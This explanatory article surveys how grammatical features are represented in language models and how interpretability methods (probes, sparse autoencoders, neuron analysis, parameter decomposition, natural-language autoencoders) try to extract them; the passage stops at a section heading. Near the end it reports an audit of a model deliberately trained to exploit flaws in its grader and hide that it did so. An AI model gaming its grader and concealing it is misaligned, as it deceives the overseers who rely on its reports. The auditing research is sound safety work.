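# Linguistic representations in large language models: why they are hard to extract, and whether they reduce to training data or objective

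## The two claims and what they mean

A large language model is a neural network, a program governed by millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that learns from a huge body of text to predict how a passage continues. Nobody marks the nouns, verbs or sentence structure in that text, yet trained models seem to have internal states that track such things. Much research goes into finding these states and working out where they come from. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) made two claims about these states in adjoining sentences of *Large Language Models*, a position paper on the capacities of these systems. They wrote that it is "not trivial to extract representations from LLMs", and that models represent their input in ways "not reducible to either their training data or objective".

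The remark about extraction is a caveat. After sketching how a model might parse "The capital city of the Netherlands", Van Dijk and colleagues added that real models do not necessarily do it that way. The remark about reducibility is central to their argument. It responds to a view Shanahan (2022) states in *Talking About Large Language Models*. On his account, when someone types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model returns "Neil Armstrong", it has answered a question about which words are most likely to come next, given how words are distributed in the public corpus of English text.

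Van Dijk and colleagues saw similar claims in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The parrot in that title stands for a system that produces strings without any grasp of their meaning. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) points out that this is a different criticism from "it only predicts the next word". A next-word predictor could in principle be sensitive to meaning, and a parrot mimics sounds without predicting anything. Van Dijk and colleagues accept the usual description of how training works, but object that it leaves out what forms inside the network during training.

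### How a language model works

Models do not process words directly. They read and predict tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. After "The capital of Germany is", to take the example in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), "Berlin" should get the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. Multiplying such conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole string:

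p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that real text comes out as probable as possible. The next-token objective is to make the following quantity, the cross-entropy loss, small over the whole corpus:

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each position in the text adds a penalty that depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and gives "are" a probability of 0.6 and "is" 0.3. The penalty is −ln 0.6, about 0.51, if the next word is "are", and about 1.20 if the next word is "is". If writers continue this phrase with "are" nine times in ten and mistakenly write "is" the tenth time, the model's average penalty is 0.9 × 0.51 + 0.1 × 1.20, or 0.58. The lowest possible average is 0.33, which a model reaches by giving "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" 0.1.

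So the objective pulls the model's probabilities toward the frequencies in the text, as *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) also describes. But most long passages occur only once, which leaves no frequency to match. To do well on new text, a model must give sensible probabilities to sequences that were not in its training text.

The adjustable numbers are the weights. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the output with the token that occurred, sends the error back through the network, and changes the weights a little. The weights stay fixed once training ends, and they store what the model has learned about English in general. Activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they differ from sentence to sentence. A grammatical feature of the current sentence, such as "the subject is plural", therefore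 has to be encoded in the activations.

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into next-token probabilities.

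In "The keys to the cabinet", the model has to predict the verb from the position of "cabinet". The stream there starts out with information about "cabinet" only, and the noun that settles the verb stands three words back. Attention brings the two together. An attention head, one of many small units working in parallel within a layer, computes for each position i a set of weightings Aᵢⱼ over the positions j that it may look at, and adds to the stream at i the vector

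hᵢ = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at position j and the matrices W_V and W_O, both learned, determine what the head picks up and how it writes it down. A head that gave most of its weighting to "keys" could carry the information "plural" over to "cabinet". A transformer with no layers at all has no such means. Elhage and colleagues showed that the best it can do is approximate bigram statistics, that is, how often each token directly follows each other token. After "cabinet", those would presumably favour "is".

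Besides the attention heads, each layer normally has a block of neurons that processes each position separately. Information can be spread across many neurons or many entries of a vector, so researchers often look for a direction in activation space, which is a vector d with as many entries as the activation vector x. The inner product d · x = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … measures how far x points along d. If this value is high for plural nouns and low for singular ones, then grammatical number lies along d, even though every entry of x may contribute a little.

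Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) give an early example in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. They trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the upcoming verb would be singular or plural. The network represented each word as a vector of 50 numbers. The direction along which these vectors varied most separated singular from plural nouns almost perfectly, although the network was never given labels for the nouns or shown the letters of their plural endings.

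Researchers use the idea that features are straight directions as a working assumption. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among several assumptions that critics have disputed, including that a feature has only one representation. A feature may also take up a few dimensions instead of one. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, traced features that early layers write into small subspaces of the residual stream and later layers read.

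Van Dijk and colleagues describe the objective as predicting masked words from context. This covers BERT, a transformer from 2018 that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Much of the older evidence about grammar comes from BERT, whose objective is closely related to next-token prediction but not identical to it.

The other qualification, which matters more for current systems, is that "the objective" of a chat model is a series of objectives. Pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a large corpus, produces a base model that continues text. To make a chat model, developers fine-tune the base model on sample prompts and responses, then train it further on human rankings of its answers, usually by reinforcement learning. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language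 models* that these steps change the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a filter to an unchanged model. Van Dijk and colleagues leave the later stages aside because they hold that models learn most of their capabilities in pretraining. Shanahan considers those stages too, and holds that chat models can still be described in terms of likely words.

### Information that is present and information that is used

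Activations are computed from the sentence, so a skilled enough analyst could recover from them much of what the sentence reveals, including whether its subject is plural. But the network may not use this information to produce its output.

Philosophers who write about representation in these models usually ask for more. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set two conditions for an internal state to represent a feature. The state must reliably carry information about the feature, and that information must guide what the system does next. For "The keys to the cabinet", the first condition holds if a probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled sentences, can read "plural" off the activations. The second holds if removing that information, and as little else as possible, makes the model stop preferring "are". The word "representation" is better kept for states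 that meet both conditions.

Real models can meet one condition without the other. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studied BERT, which has 12 layers. A probe could recover a noun's number from the noun's own activations at every layer with almost no uncertainty, but erasing that information at the noun damaged verb agreement only up to layer 8. The probe alone would not have shown that in the last four layers the choice of verb no longer depended on the number encoded at the noun, presumably because the information had by then moved elsewhere in the sentence.

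Some philosophers add that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding's 2023 criteria for language models include this condition. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it as a test, arguing that labelling a state a misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Millière and Buckner treat error as a useful diagnostic once a theory of content is in place. If a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", one can check whether its internal state encodes the subject as singular, and whether changing that state to plural restores "are". If both are true, the model made the mistake because it misrepresented the subject's number. If the state encoded plural all along, the error arose later in the computation.

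The distinction changes what "not trivial to extract" means. A linear probe can easily extract a simple feature from BERT, but it is hard to show that the model relies on what the probe extracted. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), the survey that van Dijk and colleagues cite for this claim, warns that a probe's failure to find a pattern does not prove the pattern is absent, and that a probe's success does not show how the model uses the pattern. Results also depend on the method. BERT does better than its successor RoBERTa with one technique for recovering sentence trees and worse with another.

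### Four senses of "reducible"

The second claim is harder to define because "reducible to the training data or objective" can mean at least four things: copied from the text, computable from corpus statistics, uniquely determined by the data and objective, or fully explained by citing them. Subject-verb agreement is a simple enough example for testing all four meanings.

The crudest reading is that the model replays stored text. "The keys to the cabinet are" is a poor test of this, because linguists have used the example for years and a model trained on the web has very likely seen it. Goldberg (2019), in *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, used better material, including sentences in which random words of the same part of speech and inflection had replaced the content words. These sentences were grammatical but meaningless, and it is very unlikely that anyone had written them before,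 yet BERT still performed remarkably well on their verbs. Stored whole sentences cannot explain that, though shorter stored fragments might help to. Models do memorise some passages word for word, as Millière and Buckner note, but they also produce text that is not in their corpus. The view being criticised does not require copying either, since Shanahan allows that the exact words of a likely continuation may appear nowhere in the corpus.

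A feature might instead be computable from corpus statistics. Part of number agreement plainly is. We can identify "keys" as a plural noun, without a grammar book, by counting how often it comes directly before "are" and how often before "is". Finding the subject is harder because any number of words can separate it from its verb, so no table of word sequences of one fixed length will cover every case. In an example from Linzen and colleagues, the description "on the far right that's quite old and run down" puts ten words between the subject, "building", and its verb, "is".

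Linzen and colleagues tested how well a simple statistic predicts verb form. They gave one version of their network only the nouns before the verb, in order, and it chose the right form in about 95% of cases, because most sentences are easy. When the last noun before the verb differed in number from the subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet", the versions given only nouns erred 40 to 46% of the time, compared with roughly 6% for the network given every word.

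Whether agreement is "computable from corpus statistics" depends on which statistics are allowed. If any computation counts, then every feature of every model qualifies, because training itself computes the model's weights from a corpus, an architecture and random starting numbers. The claim that a feature does not reduce to corpus statistics is therefore meaningful only if it is limited to a specified class of statistics, such as counts of short word sequences.

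A stricter reading, that data and objective permit only one representation, is false if taken literally, because the loss depends only on output probabilities. Two networks that give the same probabilities get the same score, whatever their activations are. A transformer without layers is a simple example. It multiplies each token by one matrix, W_E, to get an activation vector, and multiplies that by another, W_U, to get scores for the next token. Only the product W_U W_E affects the predictions. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_E with M W_E and W_U with W_U M⁻¹ leaves every prediction the same but can change every activation. The model's best predictions can be computed from counts of adjacent tokens, but those counts do not uniquely determine its activation vectors.

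The altered vectors are arguably the same representation in different coordinates, so the more interesting question is how much remains open once such changes are set aside. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and for verbs. It seems that a network with a single shared encoding could choose the same verbs while being organised differently from BERT.

Results on the agreement test are also evidence against the idea that the objective determines what a model learns. In 2016 Linzen and colleagues found that an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases. They concluded that this training signal was insufficient and that models would need direct instruction in syntax. Within three years, Goldberg found that BERT did very well without such instruction. The comparison is imperfect because BERT has a different architecture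 and sees the words after the gap as well as those before it. But both networks were trained to predict words in unlabelled text, and only BERT succeeded.

Someone might accept everything so far and still hold that the data and the objective are enough to explain what a model does. For example, a model writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" because writers of English make verbs agree with their subjects, and training rewards the model for matching what they write. This is a good explanation of why the model does this at all, and it works even if many different internal arrangements would have produced the same verb.

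It does less well with other questions. The LSTM that Linzen and colleagues trained on verb number made errors about 10% of the time when a relative clause containing one misleading noun separated subject and verb, and 25% of the time when the clause lacked an introductory word, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". They concluded that the network relied too heavily on function words such as "that". A defender can reply that such words are a simple and usually reliable cue, so the training data do explain the reliance. That may be right, but researchers had to test the trained network to discover it. Grzankowski and colleagues make a related point by imagining two models, one that answers baseball questions and one that gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction cannot explain why the first is good on the pitchers of the 1970s and poor on whisking eggs. The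 example counts against citing the objective alone, but someone who also cites the training text can easily explain the difference.

A model's training setup can also determine its representations without explaining them. In principle, the corpus, objective, architecture, random initial weights and order of training together determine the final weights. But listing these factors would not identify which activations encode the grammatical number of "keys", or show whether the model uses those activations.

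Van Dijk and colleagues do not say which sense they intend. They can hardly mean that grammar is missing from the data or that no computation on the data could recover it, because they observe that web text has a lot of linguistic information "hidden" in it, which models partly reconstruct. For the claim, they cite Piantadosi and Hill (2022), who argue in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that one cannot determine what a model's states mean from its architecture, data or objective, only by examining how those states relate to one another. This thesis about what an observer can infer is closest to denying that data and objective uniquely determine the representation, or that citing them explains it. It is compatible with every feature in the model having come from the text.

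## Why neurons and weights cannot be read directly, and methods that decompose them

If training data and objective do not settle what a model's states mean, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, then we have to examine the states themselves. The obvious way is to run the model on many sentences, pick one entry of an activation vector, and see what the sentences with high values have in common. In the residual stream, those sentences may have nothing in common, for a mathematical reason.

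### Coordinates without a meaning

In a transformer without layers, an invertible matrix could change every activation and leave every prediction alone. A full transformer allows much the same with rotations. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity, and turn every vector x in the residual stream into Rx. Each component reads the stream through one matrix and writes to it through another, so we can compensate by multiplying every writing matrix by R on the left and every reading matrix by Rᵀ on the right. An attention head then adds

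R W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V Rᵀ R xⱼ = R (W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_V xⱼ)

which is its old contribution, rotated. The weightings Aᵢⱼ stay the same, because the head computes them through reading matrices too. So does the output, once the last matrix has its own Rᵀ. The normalisation steps between layers complicate this a little. They rescale the stream, which is harmless, but many also treat coordinates individually, and one first has to move that part into the neighbouring matrices.

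Suppose a two-dimensional stream holds number in its first coordinate (1 for plural, −1 for singular) and tense in its second (1 for past, −1 for present). A rotation by 45 degrees turns this into 0.71 × (number − tense, number + tense). The first coordinate is now zero both for a plural subject in the past tense and for a singular subject in the present. The rotation loses no information and the model predicts exactly as before, but anyone inspecting one coordinate at a time would see a mixture of number and tense.

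*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes such a space as having a non-privileged basis. The neurons inside a layer are different, because each applies a nonlinear function to its own value. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Rotating first changes the result, so the neurons' axes are special. The rotation argument therefore gives no reason to think neurons are unreadable, and researchers gave up on reading them for a different reason.

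### More features than dimensions

Early work on image networks found some neurons that matched recognisable concepts well and others that seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous of these, in an image model called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret.

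The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that activations encode more features than they have dimensions. The smallest example is a plane. Two features fit into it at right angles, and neither disturbs the other. To fit in a third, we can use unit vectors 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Let f₁ stand for "the subject is plural", f₂ for "past tense" and f₃ for "inside a quotation". If only f₁ is active, the activation vector is f₁ itself, and its inner products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative readings, so they do little harm. If f₁ and f₂ are both active, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The two active features still have the highest readings, but at half strength, and a component that reads only f₁ gets the same value as it would if f₁ were weakly active by itself.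 If all three are active, they sum to zero, which is also the vector when none is active.

So the arrangement works only if features seldom occur together. If three features are each active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs. Interference is weaker in larger spaces. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of around 1/√4096, or 0.016, which leaves room for far more than 4,096 nearly perpendicular features, with some noise. Grammatical number is active unusually often, because almost every English sentence has a subject that is either singular or plural. A model probably keeps such a common feature fairly clear of interference and crowds the rare ones together.

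Superposition would explain why a single neuron responds to several concepts, since its axis would overlap with many feature directions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Mixed neurons do not prove it, because Lecomte and colleagues, whom they cite, showed in 2024 that neurons can mix concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

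Another obstacle is that some features do not lie along straight lines. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave Llama 3.1 8B simple arithmetic problems about ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. Distance along this curve had a correlation of 0.999 with the distance between the model's output probabilities, compared with 0.36 for straight-line distance. For letters of the alphabet, the correlations were 0.999 and 0.71. Days of the week and months form a loop instead. A single direction therefore cannot represent age in this model without distorting which ages are close to each other.

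A feature also doesn't have to sit in a single layer. Several layers may each contribute part of it, and the residual stream carries forward what earlier layers added. A tool that examines one layer at a time could therefore find only a fragment of a feature, or find the same feature repeatedly in successive layers.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the model's features are hidden directions, more numerous than the coordinates, with only a few active at any moment. The sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that searches for them without labels. It takes an activation vector h and computes

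z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces a long list z of non-negative numbers, one for each item in a dictionary that may have dozens of times as many items as h has entries. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one item, and the decoder adds up these directions in the amounts that z specifies. Training on a large sample of activations makes this loss small:

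L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ |zₖ|

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the original vector. The second penalises activity in the dictionary to encourage the network to use only a few items, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. Counting the active items would be a more direct penalty, but the count does not change under small adjustments, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Barez and colleagues point out that the network could also lower the penalty without making z any sparser, by shrinking all the values in z and lengthening the decoder's columns to match. Designers therefore usually fix each column at length one. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

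In the example of three features in the plane, the dictionary contains f₁, f₂ and f₃, and the encoder takes the inner product of the input with each one, then applies a ReLU. If only f₁ is active, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, and the decoder restores the vector exactly. If f₁ and f₂ are both active, the encoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the decoder returns half of the correct vector. No choice of encoder weights correctly reconstructs every feature alone and every pair, even though the dictionary contains exactly the right features.

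Dictionary items come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the passages on which it is most active and asking a language model what they have in common. They score the label by how well a language model can use it to predict where the item will be active. Testing only on passages with the strongest activity can inflate the scores, so *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early study of the small model Pythia-70M, also includes scores on randomly chosen fragments. It finds similar average scores for dictionaries of different sizes.

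*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) reports the best-known result for grammar, on subject-verb agreement. Marks and colleagues estimated how much each dictionary item contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, kept the largest contributors, and measured how much of the preference remained. In Pythia-70M, about 100 units, most of them dictionary items, accounted for the majority of the model's performance, while accounting for half took roughly 1,500 neurons. When a relative clause separated the subject from the verb, some items tracked the subject's number, others responded to the clause, and later ones favoured verb forms that agreed with the subject. Nobody labelled these roles in advance, but they are roughly what a linguist might have guessed.

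### Whether the items belong to the model

A readable item could still come from the autoencoder, or from the text that researchers run through the model. One way to check is to repeat the analysis on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of the same models. Some copies had the weights from before training. Others had new weights drawn at random with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one version of these kept the trained token vectors. As a lower bound for comparison, they used the trained model with each token's vector replaced by fresh noise at every occurrence.

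They sampled 100 items from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them. The same model was then given passages with certain tokens marked, and used the label to judge whether the marked tokens activate the item. On the noise inputs it did little better than chance. Scores for the randomised networks were much closer to those for the trained models than to the noise scores, and for the largest model the trained and random results overlapped. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that such scores do separate the two.

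An untrained network can contain readable features, and Heap and colleagues suggest that these come from the text. Most words are rare, so the stream of token vectors is already sparse, and a random network may largely preserve that structure or even sharpen it. A feature that responds to one particular word is easy to find, label and score, and it can exist without any learning.

To check for this, Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each item's activity spreads over different tokens. Entropy is zero for an item that responds to a single token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, while in the random ones it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth. An item for "the subject is plural" would have to respond to many nouns, so it could not be one of these single-word items. But high entropy alone is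 not enough to show that an item represents learned grammar, since the noise control had high entropy throughout. The study does not rule out that autoencoders can find learned grammar, but a readable label with a good score is poor evidence that they have.

A dictionary item that would also appear in a random network reflects which words are in the text, which can be found without a trained model. An argument from dictionary items that representations do not reduce to corpus statistics therefore needs items that a random network lacks, such as ones that track a subject across a long relative clause.

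Another test is whether two autoencoders agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared pairs trained on the same activations from different random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 items for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the items in one had a counterpart in the other. Autoencoders with the penalty on |zₖ| agreed more across runs than those that keep the k largest values. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. The model may ignore even a feature that both runs find, so agreement between runs isn't enough to show that the model uses it.

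Items also change as dictionaries grow, because of the loss function. Suppose "plural" and "animal" are perpendicular directions of length one and the model encodes "cats" as their sum. Reproducing this vector with two separate items incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single item pointing straight at "cats" incurs a penalty of only 1.41, the length of the sum. If the dictionary has room, training therefore favors the dedicated item, and the general "plural" item does not activate on "cats". A researcher would then see the "plural" item respond to most plural nouns, with gaps unrelated to the model's grammar. Neither the smaller nor the larger dictionary is the correct one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues used a second autoencoder to decompose the items of a large dictionary, and an item for "Einstein" broke down into items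 for scientists, Germany and famous people.

The same arithmetic applies to curved features. If a dictionary has perpendicular items along the axes of a circle, a point halfway between two of them has a sparsity penalty of 1.41, compared with 1 if an item points directly at it. Spreading items around the circle, one for each stretch of it, therefore lowers the loss. A weekday loop becomes separate items for Monday, Tuesday and so on, and the fact that Monday comes after Sunday is visible only in the angles between them, which the labels leave out.

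In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether dictionaries help with classification by comparing classifiers built on dictionary items with classifiers built on raw activations. They used conditions that should have favoured the dictionaries, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. The dictionaries did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage. This is disappointing for a tool meant to isolate a model's features. Some items may still match real features, since a classifier trained on labels can find a direction in raw activations well enough without a dictionary.

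### Back to neurons

Some researchers now think dictionary methods were unnecessary. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He argues instead that problems in the architecture overloaded the late layers, and that weak tools made the result look worse than it was. Cammarata reports that with later improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. He presents this account as a working hypothesis. InceptionV1 classifies images, so applying the account to language models would require separate evidence.

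Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, present evidence that individual neurons can be interpreted in a recent language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They silenced the weakest 92.2% of its neuron activations on each pass, and the prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that far outweighed the rest, judged by which parts of the network drive the neuron and which use its output. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second role connected with tornadoes. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model was 95% accurate at distinguishing a passage that activates the neuron from random text.

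Random text is an easy comparison, so a description could pass this test while missing finer distinctions. A harder test required predicting the neuron's activity on each token. Substituting these predictions for the real values where the neuron is strongly active achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair of the damage caused by removing the neuron. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles, and note that whether a neuron counts as mixed depends partly on what one considers a single concept.

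A neuron affects the rest of the model by adding one fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then used those neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

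If these results hold up, extraction was hard partly because researchers looked in the wrong place or used poor tools. The results may only partly resolve the difficulty for grammar. In "The keys to the cabinet", attention has to carry the grammatical number of "keys" to the position of "cabinet", and attention heads lack the privileged axes that neurons have. One can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between W_V and W_O without changing what the head does.

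### Taking the weights apart

The weights store what the model has learned, but they have the same ambiguity as the activations. Rotating the residual stream changes the entries of every matrix that reads from or writes to it, so a single weight means no more than a single coordinate. Some products of matrices avoid this problem because the rotation cancels out. For a head in a one-layer transformer, Elhage and colleagues computed the product W_U W_O W_V W_E, which shows, for every pair of tokens, how much attending to one raises the score of the other. In a deep model, however, the routes from input to output pass through many heads and neurons, and the number of routes multiplies with each layer.

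Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into working parts. Braun and colleagues proposed it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They write the whole set of weights θ as a sum of components,

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

and search for components that meet three conditions. The components must add up to the original weights, the model must need only a few of them for any one input, and each must be as simple as possible. A component can extend over several layers, which removes the problem of features that no single layer contains. A follow-up in the same year by Bushnaq and colleagues, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, uses pieces of the simplest possible kind, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. For each input it estimates how much of each piece the model can do without, removes random amounts up to that limit, and checks that the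 output stays the same.

For an agreement mechanism, the aim would be to find a component that the model needs when a verb must match a distant subject, and that can be removed without harm elsewhere. The 2025 tests used small networks, mostly ones whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. This is the right way to start, but it is far from recovering a grammar of English. The components have a clear advantage over dictionary items because they sum to the model's actual weights. The problem of choice remains, because a matrix can be written as a sum of simple pieces in infinitely many ways, and the second condition must be enough to determine the right one.

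Another approach is to train a model that is readable from the start. Barez and colleagues describe superposition as something ordinary architectures permit but do not make inevitable, and a designer can restrict it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most weights to be exactly zero during training, which left each neuron with only a few connections. They then removed everything a given task did not need. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the remaining circuit, early neurons detected quotation marks and distinguished single from double, and an attention head later copied the type to the end of the string.

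Agreement also requires a model to carry one piece of information across irrelevant words, so it is encouraging that a next-token objective can produce such a mechanism that people can follow from end to end. But sparser weights made models less capable at a given size, and Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. An ordinary model may also solve the task differently.

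### Translating activations into text

The newest tools translate an activation into words instead of decomposing it into parts. An older technique, the logit lens, multiplies a middle layer's residual stream by the model's output matrix, as if that layer were the last, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how small changes at a layer affect what the model computes later, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the resulting matrix to read the layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that sorts activations into clusters and learns to discard those that give poor readings, which makes it better at revealing the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But these lenses return tokens, and no single token can express grammatical information such as "the subject is plural and stands three words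 back".

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed this restriction. Their method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h and writes a text z about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the text and has to produce the vector. Training makes the average of

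‖h − AR(z)‖²

small, where AR stands for the reconstructor. The layout is that of a sparse autoencoder, with a paragraph of English in place of a list of dictionary items. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the text leading up to each activation, and then improved them by reinforcement learning. The finished versions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. In other words, their squared error was 20 to 40% of what one would get by always guessing the average vector.

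An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The verbaliser's texts suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before any Russian appeared in the answer. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. A tool with a fixed list of questions would probably not have included one about the user's native language.

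The loss does not require the text to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the training on summaries, the texts turned into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The finished verbaliser also fabricates details. For example, it may name a king who is never mentioned in a passage about a historical dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more reliable if it recurs at several neighbouring tokens.

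Verbalisers pose a subtler problem for grammar because they are themselves language models that have learned English. If a verbaliser can recover the words "the keys to the cabinet" from an activation, it can infer that the subject is plural, whether or not the original model encoded that as a feature. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbaliser is poorly placed to add such inferences because it receives only one activation, not the whole passage. This limit offers little protection when a short phrase is enough to infer the grammar. Barez and colleagues also cite work showing that one can pass standard tests of these translation tools without access to the model's internals.

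Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the method with sparse autoencoders on a practical task. They took a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that grades its answers, and to hide that it did so. An AI agent had to find out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with the text translations could succeed without seeing the training data, but the sparse autoencoders' dictionaries did not reliably help. The dictionaries had items for single quirks, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. Both tools learned from general text that did not mention the flaws. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with a dictionary trained on documents that described the flaws, so a dictionary may miss whatever is rare in its training text. The verbaliser also had an advantage because it started as a copy of the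 altered model.

Results like these are part of the background to a change of direction by Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had long aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. A full account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to reach, whereas Anthropic had already used the text translations to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Much of the case for the change concerns need rather than feasibility, since newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and several have misbehaved in ways that call for an explanation soon. A team at Google DeepMind had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering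 a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Neither decision shows that complete explanations are impossible. Researchers who have gone back to studying neurons are more hopeful about them than the field was a few years ago.

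## Classifiers trained to find grammar in activations

Sparse autoencoders and verbalisers can turn up features that nobody specified in advance. Often, though, researchers already know which feature they are after, and then they can train a classifier to find it. To build a probe for grammatical number, they run a model on sentences whose subjects they have marked as singular or plural, save the activations, and fit

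p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

A linear probe for grammatical number computes w · x + b from an activation vector x and converts the result into a probability of "plural". A result of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts only w and b, leaving the language model unchanged. A high score on new sentences means that grammatical number can be read along the direction w. Applying a rotation R to the residual stream makes single coordinates unreadable, but a probe that uses Rw in place of w gives the same results, because Rw · Rx = w · x.

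A probe with more outputs can sort words into parts of speech. It can also predict numbers, such as the probabilities (belief states) that an ideal predictor would assign to the hidden states of the process producing the text.

### Reading a parse tree from distances

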